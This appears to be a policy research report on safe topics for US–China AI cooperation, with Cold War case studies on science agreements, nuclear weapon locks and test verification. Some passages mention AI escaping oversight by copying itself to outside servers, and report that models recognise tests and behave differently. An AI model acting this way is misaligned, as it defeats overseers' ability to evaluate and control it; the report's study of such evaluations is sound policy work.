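| Advances dangerous capabilities everywhere | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal |
| Advances the rival's more | Minimal | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Exposes sensitive information | Minimal | High | Minimal |
| Gives openings for harm | Minimal | Moderate | Minimal |

A few changes lower the ratings. Each country tests its own model on its own machines, so neither gets access to the other's model or machines. The engineers replace the power company with an invented network whose flaws are all public and were repaired long ago. Both sides give their models the same published instructions and keep their own elicitation methods private. At the end, they tell each other only whether the model got past an agreed stage of the attack. They could show that a reported result is true with a verifiable audit,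 whose results an outsider can check. The test still gives each side a measure of progress, so one rating stays above "minimal".

The redesigned test is safer but less informative. A model that can exploit old flaws may or may not be able to find new ones, and a skilled attacker would get more out of it than someone following the published instructions. A government could also weaken its model before the test to make it look harmless. The redesign has in effect turned an evaluation into a protocol with a verification mechanism, and the engineers have given up much of the original test's value.

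### Topics that experts can discuss without leaking secrets

The two sides could instead change what the test measures. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes offensive capabilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, from "evasive" ones that would help an AI system escape human oversight, such as copying itself to a server that its developer does not control. If one country shows a rival how to draw out a model's offensive abilities, the rival could use those abilities against it. It is harder to see how the rival could attack anyone with a model that disobeys its own operators. By this reasoning, the engineers should test whether a model tries to escape its test environment rather than whether it can attack the power company.

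Guest and Williams, who worked at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote for organisers of Track II talks. They screened possible topics for two dangers. One is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a rival learns how advanced a country's AI is even though that country's government wanted to keep that secret. A topic passes if experts can discuss it usefully without non-public information about technical details or anyone's capabilities.

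Seven themes pass, at least in part. Three concern governance by developers, by national governments and by international institutions. The others are ways to keep dangerous AI from spreading to third countries, the routes by which AI could cause a catastrophe, some technical safety methods, and evaluations of evasive abilities. The technical methods that pass do little to make a model more useful. One example is multi-agent safety, which deals with interactions between AI systems. Even simple trading programs did real damage together in the "flash crash" of 2010. Because the interacting systems may belong to different countries, no single country can fully solve the problem.

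Guest and Williams pay close attention to what people reveal unintentionally. If an expert mentions that a company has begun testing for a particular danger, the other side may conclude that the company's models are now capable of it. The other side might draw a similar conclusion if a delegation keeps returning to biological weapons. Bucknall and colleagues' four risks do not fully cover this kind of leak, because their third risk concerns technology other than AI. The redesigned cyberattack test also leaks information, since a rival can learn something about how advanced a model is even from a single pass or fail. A government may choose to reveal that much to reassure a rival, but it should do so knowingly.

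The paper has no reason to consider backdoors because talks need no shared machines, and it sets aside the danger that a participant becomes a target for spies. It is also less reassuring about technical subjects than about governance. Guest and Williams admit that research on whether models can copy themselves may help people build more capable AI agents, and that many technical safety insights probably also spread at least some capability.

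### Overlap between American and Chinese documents

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which the two countries already agree. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and papers that accompanied new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each covered. Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap on each subject and discussed their disagreements. They rated the overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence showed different understandings or emphases.

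They found strong overlap on only four subjects: the risk that users know too little about how an AI system works, the risk that systems are unreliable, the use of AI to improve safety, and bringing different stakeholders together. Overlap was moderate on bias, robustness, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities, evaluations, outside audits and several other subjects. On audits, for example, American documents treat an independent auditor as desirable in itself, while a white paper from the Chinese company Alibaba treats one as an option for firms that cannot do the work themselves.

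The weak results matter most for a first joint project. The two countries' documents had little in common on privacy, liability, risk assessment, disclosure of information, controls on data and computing power, or pilots and testbeds. A medical AI pilot would raise at least three of these issues. Even the incident format, which scores well on risk, is a form of disclosure, so the governments might consider the format safe to agree on but still disagree about what companies should have to report.

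The overlap itself also calls for some caution, because the American and Chinese passages often come from different kinds of sources. Of the 189 American passages, 161 come from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. Of the 241 Chinese passages, 115 come from companies. In places, the study is therefore comparing White House policy with documents from companies such as Alibaba or Tencent. Similar words can also refer to different worries. CAICT tests models for information about hazardous chemicals, but it first listed the subject under unlawful content, alongside gambling and pornography, whereas the American order called for an assessment of how much AI would help somebody build a weapon.

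Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security. This seems to contradict the low ranking that Bucknall and colleagues give evaluations, although Saad Siddiqui is an author of both papers. The two positions can be reconciled if officials discuss which dangers to test for and what results should count as unacceptable, without sharing the tests themselves. For the technical standards bodies, by contrast, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend discussing ordinary product safety and leaving out national security.

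### Research that competitors have reason to share

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. A committee of eight, including scientists from Tsinghua and the University of California, Berkeley, circulated a draft and revised it after written and in-person comments. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), marks some subjects as "areas of mutual interest", where sharing widely would serve developers' own interests. It compares the developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share information on aviation safety because a crash frightens passengers away from both.

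Song and colleagues suggest that companies and countries may want to share the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable, records of serious incidents, and lessons about which risk-management methods fail. A country that finds that a new model could help criminals everywhere may also want to warn the others. Like Guest and Williams, Song and colleagues think the warning is worth sharing but the method for eliciting a more dangerous performance may be too sensitive. They also describe a "double-blind" evaluation, in which the tester cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see exactly which tests are run. This would have suited the joint cyberattack test.

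The aviation comparison is weaker for rival states than for companies. Boeing and Airbus sell aircraft in the same markets and answer to regulators that investigate crashes without the manufacturer's consent, but nobody can compel the United States or China to report an AI accident. The idea also works best for accidents. A country that suffers from its rival's failure has a reason to help prevent it, but it might see a failure that stays inside the rival's borders as an advantage.

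A second meeting, in May 2026, brought together people from 13 countries. Its report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), defines areas of mutual interest more cautiously, as work with "minimal downside risks" for those who collaborate. The new definition is closer to Bucknall and colleagues' test, which covers only what could go wrong. Recurring priorities include agreed risk thresholds, shared incident reporting, secure infrastructure for outside testers, and hardware devices that would let companies or even states prove they are keeping a promise without revealing proprietary information. The report also treats the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, as a shared international concern, because a developer cannot take such a model back once it is released.

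The report's list of contributors includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, and two from CAICT, which belongs to the Chinese state. The list includes no US federal agency. The 2025 contributors took part as individuals and did not speak for their employers, so the Singapore process is much stronger evidence of what experts from rival countries can agree on than of what their governments can.

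Bengio and colleagues also report that some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which is a problem for anyone who wants to make a joint test less sensitive. When the testing company Apollo Research examined one of Anthropic's models, the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. A model could easily recognise an invented network full of famous old flaws as a test.

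All these lists favour some form of incident reporting, verification or agreed risk thresholds, but they are not independent of one another. Song and colleagues cite Bucknall's paper for their examples of mutual interest, and Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both. Bucknall also contributed to the 2026 report. Guest and Williams thank Siddiqui for ideas that shaped their paper's appendix.

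### What the ratings leave out

The four-risk ratings are the judgement of 22 authors, none of whom gives a Chinese institution as an affiliation. They did not survey officials or publish a rule for telling "minimal" from "moderate", and they do not claim that their list of risks is complete. They also give each area one set of ratings for both countries, though the risks may differ between them. When verifying computing power, for example, an inspector who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre might find some that American export controls forbid. Chinese officials could reasonably rate that exposure as high, while American officials might see little risk in a count of chips that any company may legally buy in the United States.

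Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave benefits for later research. This limits what officials can do with the ratings, because the safest project may be the least useful. Suppose each country gains 1 from the incident format and loses 0.2 to its risks, but gains 6 from the redesigned cyberattack test and loses 2 to its risks. The format has the better risk rating, but the test leaves each country better off by 4, compared with 0.8 for the format. Governments have sometimes cooperated on a sensitive subject because the benefit was large, as when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations.

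Protocols may also deserve a worse rating than "minimal" for openings to do harm. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that both states and companies have used standard-setting for their own advantage. Under World Trade Organization rules, members are supposed to use international standards in place of domestic ones, so that no country can favour its own firms. According to the paper, Chinese actors have used this rule to justify imposing standards on foreign companies in China after pushing those standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception and keep the "minimal" rating, because a written standard gives nobody access to an AI system.

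That is a narrow idea of harm. The incident format needs a definition of "incident". Chinese negotiators might want it to include AI-generated content that breaks Chinese law, which would require American companies to report political speech as a safety failure. American negotiators might prefer a definition based on financial loss or physical injury, which would leave out much of what Chinese regulators regard as their main problem.

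## US–Soviet science agreements and shared nuclear safety devices

No rival governments are known to have opened a green lane or run a project chosen by the four-risk ratings, so the closest available test is the Cold War. Between 1972 and 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed eleven science agreements, most of them in fields far from weapons. They also cooperated, more quietly, on keeping nuclear weapons under control. Both efforts were still under way when relations worsened.

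### How the two governments picked their fields

The first four agreements, signed at the Moscow summit in May 1972, covered the environment, medicine, space, and science and technology in general. President Dwight Eisenhower had already proposed joint work on cancer and heart disease in 1958, but the Soviet government accepted only cultural and educational exchanges. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, described this history to Congress two weeks after the summit, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *U.S.-U.S.S.R. Cooperative Agreements* (1972).

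At the same hearings, Herman Pollack, who ran the State Department's science bureau, described the criteria for choosing fields. The basic one was mutual interest. Joint work also made sense where both countries were already advanced, as in atomic energy and space, or where they had similar geography to study, such as deserts, Arctic coasts and long ocean frontiers. In medicine, the negotiators began with the most widespread serious diseases.

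Pollack cared more about reciprocity than about low sensitivity. He did not list low sensitivity as a criterion, although Bundy called health, science and the environment "less sensitive areas". In Grieco's terms, reciprocity keeps the gap between the two sides' gains small.

Bundy conceded that many scientists would get more done if governments left them alone in their own laboratories, so the case for the agreements was partly political. Nixon told Congress that habits of cooperation would give both countries a growing "vested interest" in good relations, which is close to what functionalists had predicted. Bundy also thought progress was cumulative, citing arms control, where 14 years of learning about each other had made the Moscow arms agreements possible.

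The science and technology agreement ran for five years at a time. Shortly before the first term ended, President Jimmy Carter's science adviser asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the agreement's benefits, which led to the National Research Council's *Review of the US/USSR Agreement on Cooperation in the Fields of Science* (1977). A fixed term prompts this kind of review. It also lets a government end cooperation by letting the agreement lapse, as the United States did in 1982.

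### What the projects did, and who gained

*Treaties & Agreements*, a folder of declassified papers in the Reagan Library, contains the reports that American agencies had to make to Congress on the exchanges of 1981 and 1982. Some of the medical work was substantial. Doctors in the two countries ran parallel trials of carboplatin, a platinum compound that became a standard cancer drug. Another study of 1,648 heart patients compared bypass surgery in the United States with intensive drug treatment in the Soviet Union. Under the environment agreement, seismologists placed instruments around reservoirs in Soviet Central Asia to study how earthquakes begin.

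Congress wanted to know whether the two sides had benefited equally, so the agencies recorded what each had gained. Soviet botanists collected more than 1,000 varieties of wild sunflower in the United States in 1978, and in 1982 two Americans brought back over 500 varieties of Soviet grasses and legumes. American housing officials thought they had gained from Soviet experience with lightweight concrete but had given slightly more than they received on insulation. They expected that Soviet builders would be unable to use what they had learned. In physics, American experimental skill balanced Soviet strength in theory, and the National Science Foundation judged the exchange to be fair or slightly in America's favour.

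These judgements come from agencies that wanted to keep their programmes. The American reports also contain no reliable figures for Soviet spending. Soviet officials valued the agreements as part of their overall relationship with Washington, and they were keener to get applied technology than the Americans were to share it. The record is better evidence that transfers went in both directions than of which side gained more.

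Even exchanges on dull subjects involved sensitive information. American metallurgists obtained Soviet data they had sought for years on electroslag remelting, a way of purifying steel. But they had so much trouble getting into Soviet institutes for applied metallurgy that the American side suspended visits. In a project on polymer concretes, an American participant used information from the exchange to win a contract to build MX missile bases. An official screening that project for military risk would presumably have worried about American information leaking to the Soviets.

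Later assessments of the political benefits are cautious. The National Academies say the eleven agreements made détente, the relaxation of Cold War tension, visible "for a few years". Catherine Ailes and Arthur Pardee evaluated the general science agreement in a 1986 book, and Carey, in *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, reviewed it as something that could be judged either favorably or unfavorably.

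### The Apollo–Soyuz flight

The space agreement included a plan for an American and a Soviet spacecraft to dock in orbit in 1975. Cooperation had grown considerably since the first talks in 1962, when Soviet negotiators seemed hesitant to discuss even space medicine, according to NASA's history *The Partnership*.

Existing docking systems used a probe on one craft and a matching cone on the other, but the two countries' parts did not fit together, so engineers agreed on a new mechanism with the same form on both sides. Each craft carried a ring with three petal-shaped guides, and the active craft extended its ring until its guides slid between those of the other craft and latches caught. Shock absorbers took up the remaining motion, the ring drew back, and stronger latches pulled the two craft together against an airtight seal.

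For the Apollo–Soyuz docking, each side had to give the other the exact dimensions of the guides, latches and seals, the mass of its craft, its possible approach speeds and angles, and the forces the joint would have to bear. Neither side had to reveal everything behind its docking ring. The two halves worked together even though the Americans used hydraulic shock absorbers and the Soviets used an electromechanical system. Bucknall and colleagues would probably consider this closer to a shared protocol than to shared infrastructure, because the engineers could write down in advance what they needed to exchange.

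The cabin air was a harder problem. Apollo's crew breathed pure oxygen at about a third of normal atmospheric pressure, while Soyuz carried ordinary air at full pressure. A cosmonaut who moved straight from Soyuz to Apollo could have suffered decompression sickness. NASA built an airlock to connect the craft, and the Soviet side lowered the pressure in Soyuz to about two-thirds of an atmosphere to shorten the time crews needed to adjust there.

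NASA also would not send astronauts aboard a Soyuz without an explanation of why three cosmonauts had died in one in 1971. Soviet engineers explained that a valve had opened too early and let out the cabin's air. The Soviet government normally kept such details secret, so the joint flight brought out safety information that a general promise of openness probably would not have.

The Apollo and Soyuz spacecraft docked on 17 July 1975, and the crews visited each other over two days. Critics in the United States complained that Soviet equipment was unsafe and that America was giving away its technology. No second joint flight followed, and plans to join the American space shuttle to a Soviet station had faded by the end of the decade. However, a docking system descended from the 1975 design connected the shuttle to the Russian station Mir in 1995.

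### Which agreements survived the crises of 1979 to 1983

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and President Carter cut the money and staff for the exchanges. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan announced that the agreements on space, energy, and science and technology would expire the next year. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the United States ended talks to renew the transport agreement. The table follows the State Department's summary in the Reagan Library folder. Its last column gives American participation in exchanges in 1982 as a share of the 1979 level.

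| Agreement | What happened to it | Exchanges in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | Renewed in 1983 | 75% |
| Health and artificial heart (two agreements) | Extended to 1987 | 54% |
| Environment | Extended to 1987 | 45% |
| Agriculture | Renewed | 21% |
| World oceans | Extended to 1984 | 5% |
| Housing | Renewed | Not given |
| Transport | Suspended in 1983 | 50% |
| Science and technology | Lapsed in 1982 | 11% |
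| Energy | Lapsed in 1982 | 0% |
| Space | Lapsed in 1982 | Not given |

Sensitivity seems to explain some of this. Six agreements reached the end of a term between May and July 1982. Reagan's government kept the two on medicine and the one on the environment, and dropped those on space, energy, and science and technology, roughly as a supporter of starting with less sensitive fields would have predicted. When the governments later discussed a new science pact, the Americans again avoided sensitive work. Stec reports in *U.S., Soviets Explore New Basic Science Pact* that they wanted only basic science, while Soviet negotiators at first asked to restore applied science and technology.

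The atomic energy agreement fits the explanation badly. It covered fusion and particle physics, and the intelligence agencies feared that Soviet visitors would learn from American equipment. They wanted future work limited to theory and data analysis. Reagan's science office doubted that the exchanges were worth much. But the agreement came up for renewal in June 1983, after Reagan had signed a directive in January against dismantling the exchanges any further. State Department officials relied on that directive in their memos about the renewal, which are in another folder of the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements*. If the agreement had expired a year earlier, it might well have lapsed, as the space agreement did.

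Timing also helped the environment agreement, which officials decided to extend in November 1981, a month before martial law in Poland. The space agreement lapsed even though Reagan's staff thought its benefits clearly favoured the United States. In 1982 American scientists were receiving new results from Soviet Venus landers and medical scans of cosmonauts after long flights, and had little of equal value to send back. Low security risk doesn't explain well which agreements survived, because intelligence officials seldom found a risk of militarily significant transfers in any of the eleven programmes.

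Symbolism probably mattered more. The US government wanted to punish Moscow, and withdrawing from a space agreement remembered for a televised handshake in orbit was a more visible way to do so than ending a study of cholesterol. Medical and environmental agencies could also show that the exchanges helped them carry out their ordinary duties at home.

Whether an agreement remained in force was a poor guide to how much joint work was happening. The oceans agreement was still in force, but exchanges under it had fallen to a twentieth of their former level. The space agreement was no longer in force, yet American instruments flew on a Soviet satellite carrying monkeys and rats in December 1983, because NASA had separate arrangements with a Moscow institute. Across the seven agreements that remained, activity was below 20 percent of the 1979 level. State Department officials complained that they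 had kept the framework but were watching the programmes "atrophy".

Even harmless fields need someone with the authority to approve travel, so a rule against high-level meetings caused part of the damage. Without a senior American chairman, the environment agency struggled to arrange even routine business. Soviet officials said the lack of annual meetings made it harder to get funding. The number of Soviet visitors under the environmental agreement fell from 69 to 37 in a year.

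### A research institute in neutral Austria

Bundy had also worked on plans for an institute where scientists from East and West could study common problems. It opened as the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Laxenburg, outside Vienna, after scientific organisations from 12 countries signed its charter in October 1972. Systems analysis means using mathematical models to study problems with many connected parts, such as a river basin or an energy supply. Howard Raiffa, an American, was the first director, and Jermen Gvishiani, a Soviet official, chaired the council.

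The founders of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis reduced the political risk in two ways. They based it in Austria, which belonged to neither military alliance, and they made academies and similar bodies its members instead of governments. When the Reagan administration withdrew American support in 1982 and the National Academy of Sciences left, this membership rule allowed the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take over the membership with private money, so American researchers could stay. Soviet participation was never private in the same sense, because the state controlled the Soviet academy.

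The institute's best-known practical result is a model of acid rain. Researchers traced sulphur from each country's chimneys to the soil and lakes where it fell, and calculated where cuts would do the most good for the least money. European governments used the model to negotiate the sulphur protocol of 1994. Cooperation was easier because pollution crossed the Iron Curtain in both directions and armies had little reason to hide emissions data. The drawback of such safe work was that the institute was removed from decisions. It could calculate a fair set of cuts but could not make a government accept them.

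### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps it from being armed without the right code. A soldier who steals the weapon or decides to use it without orders therefore cannot set it off in the normal way. Early versions were electromechanical combination locks. Later ones used electronics and shut down after a few wrong attempts. President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons stationed in NATO countries in 1962, after members of Congress had found some of those weapons very lightly guarded.

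The United States had good reason to want locks on Soviet nuclear weapons as well as its own. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, and the retaliation would have killed people in the Soviet Union. To let the Soviets know about the idea, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, therefore described the locks in a public speech in December 1962. He did not hand over a device or explain how to fit one into a warhead.

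Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examined this and later cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Engineers who know how to make a warhead safe also know a good deal about how it works, so helping a rival with safety can expose weapons secrets. Ding argues that this risk depends on how complex the safety technology is. For a simple lock, sharing the basic idea may be enough, because the rival's engineers can design their own version without either side seeing the other's weapons. A more complex system requires tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together because they cannot put all of it in a manual. Sharing that knowledge takes long contact between the two countries' weapons scientists, and every meeting could reveal something about warhead design.

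By this account, trust between scientific communities matters most when the device to be shared is complicated. American and Russian laboratories built that trust around the end of the Cold War and later shared much more than ideas. American and Chinese laboratories had less time to build it. When Chinese experts showed interest in permissive action links in the 1990s, the locks had become far more sophisticated, and Washington declined to share them for fear of revealing too much about its weapons.

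A difference in skill may also have discouraged sharing with China. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that when nuclear cooperation began, after US–China relations opened up in the 1970s, China was a latecomer in every branch and eager to learn, while the United States led in all of them. American help was therefore useful, but the exchange was uneven. The two countries opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear threats, reports that strategic competition has since derailed the official work there. In July 2026 the centre hosted the latest round of an unofficial (Track II) dialogue that began in 2018.

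Ding's argument usefully corrects the idea that a subject is either too sensitive or safe to share. But McNaughton's speech is weak evidence that a hint changes a rival's behaviour. Soviet leaders already kept tight control of their warheads for their own reasons, and it is hard to know what their engineers took from American ideas. Helping a rival could also undo some of the safety gained, because a government that trusts its locks may feel freer to spread its weapons among more units or keep them at higher readiness.

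### Measuring each other's explosions

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 required much closer contact. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the two countries had promised not to conduct underground nuclear weapons tests with yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had not approved the treaty, because the governments disagreed about how to check each other's yields.

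Soviet officials preferred seismology, which estimates the size of an explosion from the shaking it causes far away. The same explosion shakes the ground less in soft rock than in hard rock, so an accurate estimate depends on knowing the site. The Reagan administration thought the error was as large as a factor of two, in which case a test that seismologists put at 150 kilotons might have been anywhere from 75 to 300. The administration favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and the spreading shock wave crushes it. Electrical pulses record how fast the cable shortens, and a faster shock wave means a larger explosion. An error of a factor of 1.3 would narrow the range to between about 115 and 195 kilotons.

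CORRTEX's obvious drawback was that it put one country's technicians and cables close to the other's nuclear device. Many seismologists also thought distant instruments could do nearly as well once calibrated with a test of known size. Some suspected the administration was raising the standard of proof to delay a complete test ban.

In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva, and the governments agreed to settle the technical question by testing the methods on real explosions. Under the plan described in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, each country would explode one device at its own site and both would measure the yield. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), its purpose was to make it easier to agree on verification for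 the 1974 treaty. The second test followed on 14 September at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan.

Engineers had to measure the yield without learning how the bomb worked. A cable that close to a nuclear explosion can also pick up signals that reveal information about the design, so the host could use equipment that blocked them. The Open Skies Treaty limited its sensors on the same principle. On the day of the second test, the White House urged Moscow to accept routine use of CORRTEX. Its statement, also held by the Reagan Library (1988), declared the method effective and "nonintrusive", but the United States had proposed the method and was not a neutral judge of it.

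The eventual verification protocol allowed both methods for larger tests, and the treaty came into force in December 1990. By then it had little left to limit, because the Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test that October.

The personal contacts lasted longer. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, later said that meeting the American physicists had mattered more than the monitoring procedures. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, called the experiments the key to all the later collaborations. Both men made these judgments after years of successful joint work, which may have made its beginning seem more important. But the contacts were in place when the Soviet Union collapsed and the security of its nuclear material became an urgent concern for both countries.

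### Whether the easy work led to the hard work

A functionalist can read this record as a slow success. Cultural exchanges began in 1958, the science agreements followed in 1972, and by 1988 weapons scientists were visiting each other's test sites. Science News' *50 years ago, the United States and Soviet Union joined forces* links Apollo–Soyuz to the International Space Station. The space agreement was easy to revive. Reichhardt's *U.S.-Soviet Space Talks Open* describes the first of five new working groups returning to space biology and planning to update a textbook the two sides had published in the 1970s.

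Seismology may be another link. American and Soviet scientists had run earthquake instruments together in Central Asia under the environment agreement, and in 1986 a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk. Both projects made it more normal for foreign scientists to take measurements on Soviet soil.

Some officials believed in spillover but saw it as a danger. In 1983 John Lenczowski of the National Security Council wrote that an official exchange encouraged private ones, which the government could not control and Soviet intelligence could exploit. Scientific exchanges also spilled over into human rights. American physicists visiting under the atomic energy agreement pressed their hosts about Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist whom the Soviet government had sent into internal exile, and his wife asked American diplomats to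 preserve the agreement for that reason.

The order of events suggests that the two governments did not need to cooperate on safe subjects before taking up dangerous ones. Kennedy's officials talked about weapon locks a decade before the science agreements. The two governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 and promised in 1971 to guard against accidental or unauthorised launches. Nixon and Brezhnev signed their first agreements limiting nuclear arms two days after the space agreement. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies also reports that both Russians and Americans date cooperation between their weapons scientists from the 1988 experiment, not from earlier exchanges.

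This second reading is more convincing for weapons, while the first explains the return to space fairly well. People who had worked together on spacecraft could resume quickly when their governments let them, but they did not stop either government from cutting the programme. A common danger also did not produce agreement without political support. The test treaty took 16 years to come into force, and the weapons laboratories began to work together only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

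## The US–China science agreement and the Clean Energy Research Center

The science agreement between the United States and China has lasted much longer than its Soviet counterpart. President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979, a few weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The United States wanted closer ties with China partly as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). For 45 years the agreement allowed joint work in almost any subject. In December 2024 the governments renewed it with a narrower scope that leaves out AI.

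From 2009 the two governments also ran the Clean Energy Research Center, which brought companies into joint work on cars, coal and buildings. Its members had to agree in advance on who would own their inventions.

### An umbrella for agency projects

Government agencies sign their own arrangements under the agreement, which does not itself fund or require research. The Congressional Research Service estimates there are 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements, on subjects from agriculture to nuclear safety. A Joint Commission plans the work. The commission should ordinarily meet once a year, alternating between the two countries, according to the agreement's text as reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy leads the American side, and the Ministry of Science and Technology leads the Chinese side.

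A study of folic acid, a B vitamin, shows what each country could gain. In the 1990s American and Chinese health researchers followed almost 250,000 pregnancies to find out whether the vitamin prevents defects of the brain and spine. These defects were unusually common in northern China, so a study there could detect an effect with far fewer women than it would have needed in the United States. Among northern women who took the pills around the time of conception, the rate was 1 per 1,000, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 among women who took none. Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy write in *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that a decades-long joint study has helped to prevent millions of birth defects. They also think joint influenza surveillance has been critical to improving the seasonal vaccine.

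The environmental work was useful to Americans too. Cohen and Simon (2024) report that joint climate studies advanced carbon capture, which American energy companies could use to meet emissions rules, and collected atmospheric data that helped explain air pollution in American cities.

### Two short extensions and a narrower renewal

The agreement normally runs for five years at a time. When it was about to expire in August 2023, the governments extended it for six months to negotiate new terms, and then for another six. They still had no new text on 27 August 2024, so the agreement lapsed. On 13 December officials signed a five-year extension. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) reports that the extension took effect retroactively from 27 August. The agreement therefore runs until August 2029.

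The State Department said the renewed agreement covers only basic research, which aims to understand something rather than make a product. According to SecurityWeek, the department also said the agreement does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies, which include AI and quantum computing. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), a Chinese account, likewise reports that the agreement covers climate, oceanography, geology and the collection of influenza and air-quality data, but not AI or semiconductors.

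The new text also applies only to work between governments. American officials had always thought of the agreement as governing their own agencies, but Chinese officials had treated it as supporting university cooperation too. In China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), Mark Cohen, a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, criticises this change because private partners are often more vulnerable than officials when relations are bad. Cohen also notes that before starting any technological collaboration, American agencies must now clear it within their own government.

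Several terms protect visiting scientists. Each government "shall" use its best efforts to let the other's staff and equipment in and out promptly, and to give them access to places, institutions, data and materials. Under another clause, "Neither Party should arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse, or coercively threaten or intimidate" anyone involved in the joint work, or subject them to an exit ban. The American delegates in Suzhou had asked for such a commitment a year earlier. This clause is weaker than the promise about entry because it uses "should", and negotiators normally use "shall" for a binding duty.

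A new annex on data requires transparency and reciprocity, and sets up a way for agencies to exchange government data voluntarily. Seligsohn and Kennedy see it as a response to China's Data Security Law of 2021, which made it harder for foreigners to work with Chinese data. Energy Daily reports that the agreement also lets either government leave if the other does not comply.

### What the agreement leaves for AI

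American and Chinese agencies cannot use the agreement to develop an AI model together. It is less clear whether they can use AI as a tool in a permitted subject. Many climate scientists now use neural networks as routinely as statistics, and a rule that excluded every project using them would leave little climate science to share.

A shared disease-forecasting model probably exceeds both limits, because engineers would be developing an AI system and a working forecast is an application of research. The agencies could still exchange influenza data under the agreement and let each country train its own model. This kind of coordination would expose less than collaboration, but neither side would learn how to check the other's model.

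The agreement does little for AI safety research either. The exclusion depends on the technology, and the officials who clear projects in advance have no stated reason to treat research on making a model safer differently from research on making it more capable. The two governments are handling AI in separate official talks instead. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists the results of the September 2026 summit, includes those talks but not the science agreement.

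### The case against renewal

In June 2023 the Republican chairman of the House of Representatives' select committee on China and nine colleagues wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken to oppose renewing the agreement, according to China-US Focus. Their main concern was civil–military fusion, a Chinese policy under which civilian laboratories and companies share their advances with the armed forces. If the policy works as intended, whatever a Chinese civilian scientist learns can reach a weapons designer, and calling a field civilian does not protect the United States. The objection therefore applies to the whole approach of starting with low-sensitivity fields.

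The letter compared a 2018 project under the agreement, in which American and Chinese weather agencies launched balloons carrying instruments, with the Chinese surveillance balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. Weather services have launched balloons since the nineteenth century, so it is unlikely that China needed this project to learn how.

Other objections concern relative gains. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement, which China had commercialised without any commercial benefit to the United States. This suggests an imbalance, although a patent count does not measure how much the inventions were worth or what Americans gained in other ways. Critics also call China an unreliable partner. It reportedly withheld influenza strains needed for American vaccines,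 and in 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. This is a serious objection to choosing health as the first field, because access failed in the kind of work where it mattered most.

Supporters reply that ending the agreement would not stop most of the exchanges that worry its critics. A September 2024 select committee report on American know-how reaching China identified thousands of papers that Americans with Pentagon funding had written with Chinese co-authors. Most were university papers, and writing them did not require a government-to-government agreement. The agreement gives American agencies a basis for demanding access, data and fair treatment. Seligsohn and Kennedy add that joint work helps the United States see what Chinese laboratories are doing, and that learning now goes in both directions.

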